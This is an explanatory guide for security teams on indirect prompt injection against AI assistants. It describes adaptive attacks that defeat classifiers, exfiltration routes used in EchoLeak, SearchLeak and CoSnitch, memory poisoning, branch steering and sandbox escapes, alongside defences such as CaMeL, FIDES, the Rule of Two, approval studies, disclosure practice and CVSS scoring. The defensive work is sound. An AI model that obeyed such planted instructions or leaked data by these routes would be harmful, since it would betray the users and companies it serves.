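Protect AI and PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. In some tests, Protect AI misclassified the secret the attacker was trying to steal as an attack and removed it. PIGuard was the only defence in the table that kept the success rate of adaptive attacks below 80%, but few companies would accept an assistant that fails three tasks in five. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well at a detection threshold that users would accept.

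They also write that all the classifiers substantially harmed usefulness, but their figures don't support this for PromptGuard. Gemini completed 72% of tasks with it and 74% without it. PromptGuard seems to have barely reduced usefulness because it blocked little, since the fixed attack still succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 30% with no defence. A low false-alarm rate is therefore uninformative without the detection rate.

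The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, are more encouraging. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The drop with spotlighting is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences added no protection. It is probably too large to be chance in a sample of 80, although results varied a lot between runs of the search. The researchers expect that a bigger search budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a company that tested with only that attack could not have told which defence helped.

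The number of tries an attacker needs matters as well as the final success rate. PIGuard raised the median number of tries the search needed against Gemini from 13 to 46. In the competition, where people submitted one attempt after another, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. That would seriously hinder an attacker who can send a purchasing department only a handful of documents before it becomes suspicious.

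The competitors watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and the search against classifiers used their confidence scores. A stranger who emails a PDF to a company sees none of this, but they can buy a subscription to the same assistant, fill an account with invented data and revise the PDF there until it works. A company with unusual settings or its own added filter is harder to imitate than one that uses the default setup.

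Other researchers had reached similar conclusions with other methods. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50% against each. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025) reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code could read a defence's code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks that exploit them. This raised attack success rates against the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT by up to 50–60%. An attacker no longer needs much expertise to adapt to a defence whose code is public.

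### Defences published since

Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined several methods in a system that scans the user's message, labels retrieved documents as having less authority than the operator's instructions, and checks the reply before the user sees it. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, it cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single method they compared it with left the rate at 38.6%, and an existing guardrail product left it at 35.1%. The system added a median delay of 61 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice.

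These figures support using several defences together, at least against attackers who don't adapt. But the researchers tested on a prepared set of 5,080 samples, which included attacks that users typed themselves and excluded attacks optimised with a model's internal calculations. All three models are old. An 11.3% success rate also means that about one attack in nine still succeeds. The first layer examines only the user's message, so only the other two apply to an injected document.

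Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 5% of planted instructions, the product is 0.5%. But an attacker who adapts keeps the versions that pass the classifier and then looks among them for one that the model obeys, so the real rate can be much higher. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

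Training against an attacker that keeps adapting is more promising. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they had generated. OpenAI's training against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, is similar and may help explain GPT-6 Astra's good results in the tests described earlier, although Gray Swan's attacks were not adapted to Astra.

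### What the large vendors deploy

The four largest vendors of assistants combine these methods. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it uses spotlighting and a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it also sells to developers. In June 2025, Google described a similar combination for Gemini, with classifiers that scan content, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, and training against attacks. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it plants instructions in simulated web pages during training, rewards Claude for refusing them, and scans untrusted content as it enters the context window. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it repeatedly uses an automated attacker to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them.

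Microsoft's experience shows how such a combination can fail in a real product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions among the defences that the EchoLeak attack evaded in 2025. A year later the same research team, now at Cato, tested Copilot again. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks, and Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

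Three successes by skilled researchers don't give the filter's failure rate, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many cruder attacks it stopped in the same year. But *The Attacker Moves Second* would lead one to expect this result, which came from a product in daily use where the attackers had no special access. In all three cases, Microsoft finally protected customers by closing the route through which data left.

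### Whether an imperfect defence is worth having

OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" while arguing for working on it. The company compared the problem to scams, which banks and email providers can make rarer and less profitable even though nobody expects to eliminate them. On this view, a company that waits for a complete solution will have no protection and no assistant, whereas each improvement in detection or training prevents some thefts.

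Others think the comparison sets the standard too low. Willison has written that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because the attacker will look for the other 5%. A parameterised query stops every SQL injection through that query, and if one gets through, the programmer has made a mistake that somebody can find and fix. When a classifier misses a planted instruction, it may still be working as its developers expected. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares such guardrails to a safety barrier at a dangerous bend where the engineer should have banked the road instead. The criticism is reasonable, but guardrails do stop some attacks, and no vendor yet knows how to fix the underlying weakness.

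Both sides are right, but about different attackers. Suppose a purchasing department receives 5,000 documents a year, 20 of which contain a crude planted instruction, and the assistant obeys 5% of these instructions. The company can expect one successful attack a year. A classifier that blocks 80% of the crude instructions would reduce that to one every five years. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would also hold up about 25 harmless documents a year, which most companies would accept. But if a supplier has tested versions of a document on its own copy of the assistant until one worked, the classifier may not reduce the risk from that document at all.

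Giving an assistant more access because it has a good classifier is a mistake. If a company would not let the purchasing assistant both read rivals' quotes and email outsiders without a classifier, a classifier that a determined attacker can get past is a poor reason to allow it. Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tried, but still call classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks as part of a wider defence.

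### Testing a defence before relying on it

A company should measure false alarms on its own documents, because a vendor's test set may contain nothing like them. It can run a few months of genuine supplier documents through the classifier and have someone check each alert. If 3,000 documents produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below about 0.1%. The sample should include documents full of legitimate instructions, such as order forms, onboarding guides and the security team's own training slides about prompt injection, since these are the most likely to trigger false alarms.

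The tester then needs to measure the attack success rate on the same documents, and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes, with the defence on and with it off. With PromptGuard, this comparison would have shown how little the filter contributed. If the vendor doesn't let customers turn a defence off, the tester can still measure the whole product but can't tell which part of it is working.

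Next, someone who knows how the defence works should spend a few days trying to get past it with harmless planted instructions, seeing the result of each attempt. Nasr and colleagues recommend that a defence's developers do this by hand, because they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. A buyer can ask who attacked the defence, how many tries they had, whether they knew how it worked, and what their final success rate was. A vendor that answers only with a public benchmark score has probably not tested its product against an attacker who adapts.

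The product's response to a classifier alarm also matters. Blocking the whole document is the safest response but also the most annoying, and employees who lose a proposal that way may paste its text into another assistant with no filter. Removing only the suspicious passage keeps the rest usable, but the summary may omit a genuine clause, so the assistant should tell the user what it left out. A warning that asks the employee to decide works only if alerts are rare. If only one alert in 54 were real, most people would soon approve them all without reading them.

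## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

A determined attacker can probably get some planted instruction past both the classifier and the model, so a company also has to limit what the assistant can do once it obeys. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision. If the purchasing assistant can search the quotes folder and send email, it could at worst send every rival's prices to a stranger. Restricting it to writing drafts, with no other way to send data out, reduces the worst outcome to a misleading draft.

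### Restrictions in order of cost

The easiest restriction is to disconnect services the assistant doesn't need. A purchasing team may use the mailbox and the quotes folder every day but never the code sandbox or the personnel files. Niu and colleagues showed how much removing a feature can help. Malicious plugins, add-on programs that run inside the agent, succeeded every time on the unhardened platforms, whichever model was in use. SeClaw doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Partly for that reason, the success rate of all attacks against GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% on SeClaw. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform, so that model gained almost nothing.

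Read-only access makes a little more work for the employee, who then has to send the reply or move the file. It stops the assistant from deleting records or emailing strangers, but anything the assistant reads can still leak by another route. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, so an administrator should keep new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

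The employee can open a stranger's file in a separate session with no connectors or memory, where a planted instruction could expose very little data, but the assistant then can't compare the proposal with the company's own records. Pasting the assistant's whole summary into a connected session could carry planted text across, much as SearchGPT's answers carried it into ChatGPT. The employee should copy over only short facts, such as the price and the delivery date.

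Closing exit routes means giving up live web pages, images and link previews, and often only the vendor can close them. Approval is the most burdensome measure because it takes an employee's attention every time, and the evidence below suggests that people are poor at it. A company should require it only for risky actions that it can't forbid.

### Six designs for restricted agents

Developers can build some of these limits into the agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs:

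- **Action selector.** The model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A planted instruction can't add a call, but it can change what goes into one, such as the body of an email.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number or a yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
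- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, which the privileged model can pass on by name without reading them.
- **Code-then-execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation.** The application turns the user's request into a query, then removes the request from the context window before the model writes its answer. This protects against malicious text that the user typed or pasted.

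Map-reduce suits a purchasing department that wants to compare five proposals. An isolated model reads each one and returns only a price and a delivery date, and an ordinary program ranks the results. A dishonest supplier could still get a false price recorded for its own proposal, but the proposal's text can't alter a rival's price or reach the ranking program. The comparison also omits everything except price and delivery date, such as an unusual warranty clause.

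### How CaMeL handles the supplier's proposal

CaMeL, a 2025 design from a team that included Google DeepMind researchers, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", where capabilities are tags that record where each piece of data came from and who may have it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how the parts fit together:

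1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any emails or files.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer as a tagged variable. Anything the program makes from that variable inherits its tags.
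5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

Suppose the employee writes, "Summarise the supplier's latest proposal and email the summary to priya@ourcompany.example." The planning model might produce this simplified program:

```
proposal = latest_attachment(sender="supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", proposal)
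send_email(to="priya@ourcompany.example", body=summary)
```

The PDF contains an instruction to find rival suppliers' quotes. The quarantined model may well follow it, but the model has no search tool and the program has no step that searches for quotes, so the planted instruction can only change the summary. Priya's address came from the employee's request, so the interpreter treats it as trusted. If the program had taken the address from the proposal, the address would have kept its untrusted tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a policy can check the tag on a recipient's address before the email is sent.

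A harder request is "Answer the questions in the supplier's proposal." The program has to extract the questions, search the company's files for answers and send those answers to the supplier. An attacker could plant a question about rivals' quotes, and the search would retrieve them. A fixed plan alone wouldn't prevent this leak, because the employee asked for every step. CaMeL can prevent it if the quotes are tagged for the purchasing team only, since the interpreter would then block sending them to the supplier. Someone at the company has to define that tag and the policy first.

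### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) say it completes 67% of the tasks there. They work for a security company and propose additions to the design. They say CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data. That would block even the email to Priya, because an outsider's document influenced the summary. A more useful policy would allow outside text in the body of an internal email but not in the recipient's address.

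A test from November 2026 found a much larger loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, studied attacks that leave the action alone and change one of its details. For example, the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier, and text from an attacker supplies a different account number. The assistant makes the expected payment to the wrong account. The researchers built 144 such cases on AgentDojo's simulated services, each with a harmless version for comparison. These are the results with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model:

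| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| Spotlighting | 92% | 69% | 26% |
| MELON | 87% | 79% | 3% |
| CaMeL with policies | 44% | 0.7% | 29% |
| AuthorityFlow | 83% | 9% | 27% |

Only one attack in 144 got past CaMeL, but CaMeL failed more than half of the harmless tasks. MELON and spotlighting helped far less, probably because the attack doesn't need a suspicious new action that they could block. AuthorityFlow is the researchers' own defence, so they had a reason to present it favourably. It decides which source may set each detail, so a payee record might set the account number while the invoice sets the amount. This preserves most of the useful work, but a language model makes those judgements, and Wang and colleagues say it needs to become more robust.

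The gap between 67% and 44% probably reflects different tasks, models and policies. CaMeL is likely to lose the most on work where an outside document legitimately supplies the details, which is common in purchasing.

*ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was slower than simple filters on AgentDojo. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to become unmanageable in organisations with hundreds of tools. They also describe leaks that the tags don't catch. For example, if a program opens an outside page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

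### FIDES, Microsoft's version

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that also tracks labels but lets the planner work step by step. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if purchasing and finance can read one file, and finance and legal can read another, only finance can read a summary of both.

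Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it, and the second allows a message to go only to people permitted to read everything in it. Under the first policy, an ordinary agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it opened a stranger's email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables and lets the planner query a quarantined model about it.

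The planner sometimes needs information from a document before it can choose the next step. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to schedule any meeting that a supplier has requested, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no on whether the supplier requested one. The planner can safely read that answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit, but the attacker can still make the answer wrong.

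On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policies and never against FIDES with them. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent either once the researchers added policy checks to it, but FIDES completed more tasks under those checks, averaging 50% across the four simulated environments, compared with 42%. Without any checks, the ordinary agent completed 84%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, so the checks might reduce task completion less with a current model.

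The result of zero also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive. If it labels a shared folder as trusted because only colleagues use it, the policy won't block an attack hidden in a supplier's proposal saved there.

### Testing the Rule of Two on a mail assistant

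Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it doesn't need a new kind of agent. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but it covers more than data theft because C includes actions such as deleting a file.

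An assistant that reads and answers mail has all three properties. The table shows what happens to the purchasing department's assistant when the company removes each one.

| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read and answer mail from approved senders | An intruder writes from an approved supplier's mailbox |
| B | Answer each message using only that message and public information | It sends a false statement or an unwanted promise in the company's name |
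| C | Read all mail, search files and write drafts | A draft is misleading, and the employee sends it |

Most departments would remove C, for the same reason that outside communication is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to give up.

Meta's looser way to remove C lets the assistant send mail to trusted recipients without approval. That stops prices from going straight to a stranger, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the assistant to email a coworker, for example to ask them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The company would also have to block the other ways data can leave, because an assistant that can't send email but can display an outside image still has C.

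The rule has a gap because it counts properties only within a session, and each session starts with a fresh context window. An assistant could read a stranger's file in one session, save a planted instruction from it to memory, and then load that memory in another session that has private data and can send email. Neither session appears to have all three properties. To apply the rule safely, a company has to treat memory, and any file the assistant wrote after reading outside text, as untrusted input.

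Meta allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For instance, an agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be permanent because the planted text remains in the context window. Meta also says that the rule doesn't prevent false answers, and that a design that satisfies it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

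### What an approver has to see

User approval can stop an attack only if the request contains enough information to reveal it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show the script's code.

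OpenAI recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. For an email from the purchasing assistant, that means the recipient's full address, the text and every attachment. The request should also give the source of the important details. "Pay £48,317.26 to an account number found in Tuesday's email, which differs from the supplier's record" gives the employee a reason to stop.

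Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can have the assistant encode data in invisible characters, which even a careful reader can miss, so the software should remove them before displaying the text. They add that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen. Some products also let the approver correct a request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who may change the details before the action runs.

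### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of user approval, though Anthropic was arguing for an alternative. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

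Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The human testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would, which may have made them careless. But in Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users also approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

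Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on automatic review, and some first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

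The people who set rules did worst, letting through 148 of 245 excessive actions (60%), about 20 percentage points more than people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and they then approved 133 of the 148 actions themselves. A company that wants firm limits should therefore set the "never" rules centrally.

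People in Yan's study caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive. Planted instructions are rare among hundreds of routine requests, so Anthropic's figure is a better estimate of how much an office worker would catch. Neither study tested approval against planted instructions, and an attacker can make a bad request look more ordinary than a clearly dangerous command.

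Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, but the higher rate suggests that they read them. The purchasing assistant could present one plan for a task and ask again only if it needs to contact someone outside the company or change a payment. To test whether employees catch bad requests, the company can occasionally insert a harmless fake one, such as an email to an unknown address in a test account, and count how many employees refuse it.

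### Restricted modes as they stand now

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks ways data could leave, without asking the user about each one. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, February 2026) presented it for business customers with high security needs, such as executives. The announcement also introduced a standard label for features whose network risks OpenAI hasn't yet fully dealt with.

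OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it doesn't send live requests to an outsider's server. It may not display images in ordinary replies. Deep research and agent mode are off, code in the Canvas editor can't use the network, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. Willison (2026) thought the setting looked "really good", which is reasonable because these limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

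Several gaps matter to a company that relies on it:

- Users can still upload files, and the setting doesn't change memory, so a planted instruction in the supplier's PDF might save itself for later.
- On personal accounts and small business plans, a user can turn the mode off for one chat. A bad memory saved in a locked chat could then act in an unlocked one.
- In workspaces that a company manages, the mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow.
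- The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

For managed workspaces, OpenAI advises against allowing any untrusted app, and against write actions whose results an attacker could see, such as a comment on a ticket that the supplier can read. A tester should turn the mode on, connect the apps that employees use and repeat the exit tests, including one that writes to each shared record.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most paid plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the feature to most Claude apps. The classifier can still make mistakes, so auto mode is a weaker guarantee than disabling a feature. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it, but it still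 missed 7% of the test attacks. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Attacks that use only permitted actions

Even an enforced plan can go wrong if it contains a choice that depends on untrusted information. Suppose the employee asks an agent to check a supplier's website and renew the contract if it has expired. A false notice on the page could make the agent renew a contract that is still valid, using only steps that the employee approved. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a screen and found that fake buttons could make them follow a dangerous branch of their own plan.

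*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA. Before the agent starts, COBRA decides what the agent may send on each path and to whom. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four published benchmarks, but these limits don't help the agent determine whether the contract has really expired.

Attacks can also spread when agents pass work to each other. CaMeL's design assumes that the planning model's request comes from a trusted user. That assumption may be false if a second agent writes the request after reading a customer database. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how an instruction planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. The receiving agent needs the message's tags as well as its text.

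False content is the hardest case, because the attacker may not need the assistant to take any action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper containing praise for itself that leads an agent to write an overly favourable review. FIDES has the same limit, since a planted instruction can make its quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. A supplier could use this to hide a price increase, and no rule about tools or recipients would stop it.

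For decisions that involve money, the company can put the final check outside the assistant. The payment system can refuse any account that isn't in the verified supplier record, whatever the assistant requests, and the company can change that record only after phoning a number it already had. The assistant can also show the page and clause in the proposal behind each figure in its summary, and the employee can check the price and main terms against the visible document before choosing a supplier.

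## Reporting a flaw, rating its severity and checking the fix

If a company finds that its assistant can be hijacked, it can disconnect a mailbox or add a check on payments, but usually only the vendor can fix the flaw. The finder normally reports the flaw privately and publishes the details once the vendor has had time to act, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In between, the vendor has to confirm the flaw, rate its severity, fix it and test the fix. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, outsiders see little of that work.

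### A report the vendor can reproduce

An engineer has to make an attack work before fixing it, and an assistant may not respond the same way twice. One screenshot of a success is therefore weak evidence. A useful report on the purchasing assistant would include:

- the product, subscription plan and application, with the time of each attempt so that the vendor can find it in its logs
- the injected document in its original format, and exactly what the employee typed
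- the connectors, memory and other settings that were on
- the number of attempts, and how many reached each stage of the attack
- the result with a clean version of the document
- the test server's log entry for the invented price.

The success rate also determines how many attempts it takes to check the fix. If the attack worked in 10 of 20 attempts and the fix did nothing, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If it worked in 4 of 20, the tester needs 14 failures in a row to bring that chance down to about 4% (0.8¹⁴). Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so it is sensible to run more than the minimum.

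Someone who finds a flaw has to decide how much of the attack to build before reporting it. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functioned before it found EchoLeak. Ravia writes that the team gave Microsoft several attack chains, which is more useful than one because engineers can see which weaknesses the chains share. A vendor with the source code could probably have finished the work faster from an early, partial report. But vendors sometimes dismiss partial reports, so anyone who reports early should at least demonstrate one concrete harm, using invented data.

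### Triage, scope and payment

In triage, the vendor decides whether the flaw is real, whether it counts as a security problem and how urgent it is. Tenable (2026) published a timeline of one case at Microsoft. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and Microsoft acknowledged the report the same day. Two days later, Microsoft asked for a draft of Tenable's advisory. Tenable agreed to share one but kept the final say over the content and publication date. On 18 December, Microsoft confirmed the bug, classed it as a critical information disclosure and said it expected a fix in mid-February. On 1 January, about six weeks before the expected fix, it awarded a bounty, which is a payment for reporting a flaw. A bounty is therefore good evidence that the vendor accepted a report, but customers may still be at risk when it is awarded.

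Vendors don't always agree that a planted instruction is a security flaw. OpenAI treated Rehberger's first report about false memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue. That distinction is defensible, since a model that accepts a false statement hasn't broken any permission rule. But it is hard to maintain in practice, because accepting planted text can also lead a model to leak data, as Rehberger's later attack on the same feature showed.

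In another case, researchers built a website that offered Claude a page of links in alphabetical order, so that Claude could reveal private details through the links it chose to open. They obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic accepted that the flaw was real. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic paid no bounty because it said its own staff had already identified the problem. Anthropic then stopped the web tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

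Paying only the first finder is reasonable, but an outsider can't check who was first. A vendor that says it already knew about a flaw could be more convincing if it gave the date of its internal report. It matters more to customers that the flaw was still open when the researchers used it, even though Anthropic said it had known.

Vendors can also disagree about the severity of similar findings. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes work by Pillar Security on Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. Google downgraded the two reports it received. According to Techzine, OpenAI paid a bounty and fixed a flaw in how Codex used its list of permitted commands. Codex checked only a command's name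 against the list, although the command's parameters could make changes.

| Vendor | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Information disclosure found by Tenable | Rated it critical and paid before the expected fix |
| Google | Two coding-agent findings by Pillar | Lowered the severity |
| OpenAI | False memories planted by a web page | Closed it as model safety |
| OpenAI | Codex's list of permitted commands | Fixed it and paid |
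| Anthropic | Data leak through a choice of links | Fixed it but didn't pay, because staff already knew |

These were decisions about individual reports, and bounty terms change, so a finder should read the vendor's current terms before testing. The terms should make clear whether attacks through documents are in scope, whether the finder may test them on the live service, and whether accepting payment restricts publication. It also helps to describe the access an attacker gains, because "An outsider can read the quotes folder" is harder to dismiss as a model-safety problem than "the assistant follows hidden text".

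### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Two 2026 attacks by Varonis show how confusing severity ratings can be. In both, clicking a link to a genuine Microsoft address immediately ran the attacker's prompt.

SearchLeak affected the search function in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which covers a company's mail, meetings and files. The attacker's prompt made Copilot find an email and write part of it into the address of an image. Taler explains that the filter meant to turn any HTML in the reply into harmless text ran only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already requested the image, and Microsoft's Bing passed the data to the attacker. The fix is to clean each piece of the reply before the page displays it.

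Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Its explanation of the protections included an undocumented setting that let a link do so. A link using this setting could make Copilot search a connected Gmail account and send the results to an outside server. Varonis writes of data leaving "enterprises", but that would require an employee to have connected work accounts to this consumer assistant.

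A vendor that accepts a report may assign the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for one software vulnerability. The CVE record usually includes a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those from 9.0 to 10 are critical.

SearchLeak is CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium, but labels it "Critical" on Microsoft's own separate severity scale. Varonis accurately repeated Microsoft's label when it called SearchLeak critical. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* turned the label into a "10/10" rating, which doesn't match any published score.

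### Working out a CVSS score

A CVSS 3.1 score combines the damage a flaw can do with how easy it is to exploit. The damage part starts with three ratings: confidentiality (C), for exposed data; integrity (I), for altered data; and availability (A), for disrupted service. Each is worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. They combine as

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A).

If the damage stays within the vulnerable part of the system, the impact is 6.42 × ISS. For a flaw that exposes important data and does nothing else, ISS is 0.56 and the impact is 3.595.

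CVSS calculates exploitability by multiplying 8.22 by four values. An attack over a network counts as 0.85, low complexity as 0.77 and no need for an account as 0.85. The last value is 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does. To get the final score, CVSS adds the impact and the exploitability, caps the sum at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth.

- **No user action:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Adding 3.595 gives 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**.
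- **One click:** 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835. Adding 3.595 gives 6.430, which rounds up to **6.5**.

The second calculation is Microsoft's score for SearchLeak. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which assesses flaws separately, gave it 7.5. *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) includes a change history showing that the scores differ because NVD analysts recorded no user action on 8 June. Their other ratings matched Microsoft's. Microsoft's rating fits the attack better because the victim had to click a link. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw that only exposes data. Microsoft scored that flaw 7.5 because no click was needed.

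The list of ratings behind a score is called its vector. Comparing vectors explains scores that otherwise look odd:

| Flaw | User action | Damage beyond the vulnerable part | Type of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24299, the font flaw in Copilot | Yes | No | Data | 5.3 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft's rating | Yes | No | Data | 6.5 |
| SearchLeak, NVD's rating | No | No | Data | 7.5 |
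| ReLeak's sandbox flaw | No | Yes (inferred) | Data | 8.6 |
| CoSnitch | Yes | No | Data, integrity and availability | 8.8 |
| EchoLeak | No | Yes (inferred) | Data, plus a little other damage | 9.3 |

The font flaw scored lowest because Microsoft rated its attack complexity high, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows. That rating lowers the complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44, which cuts the exploitability score to 1.620. Microsoft labelled this flaw "Critical" too, despite its lower score.

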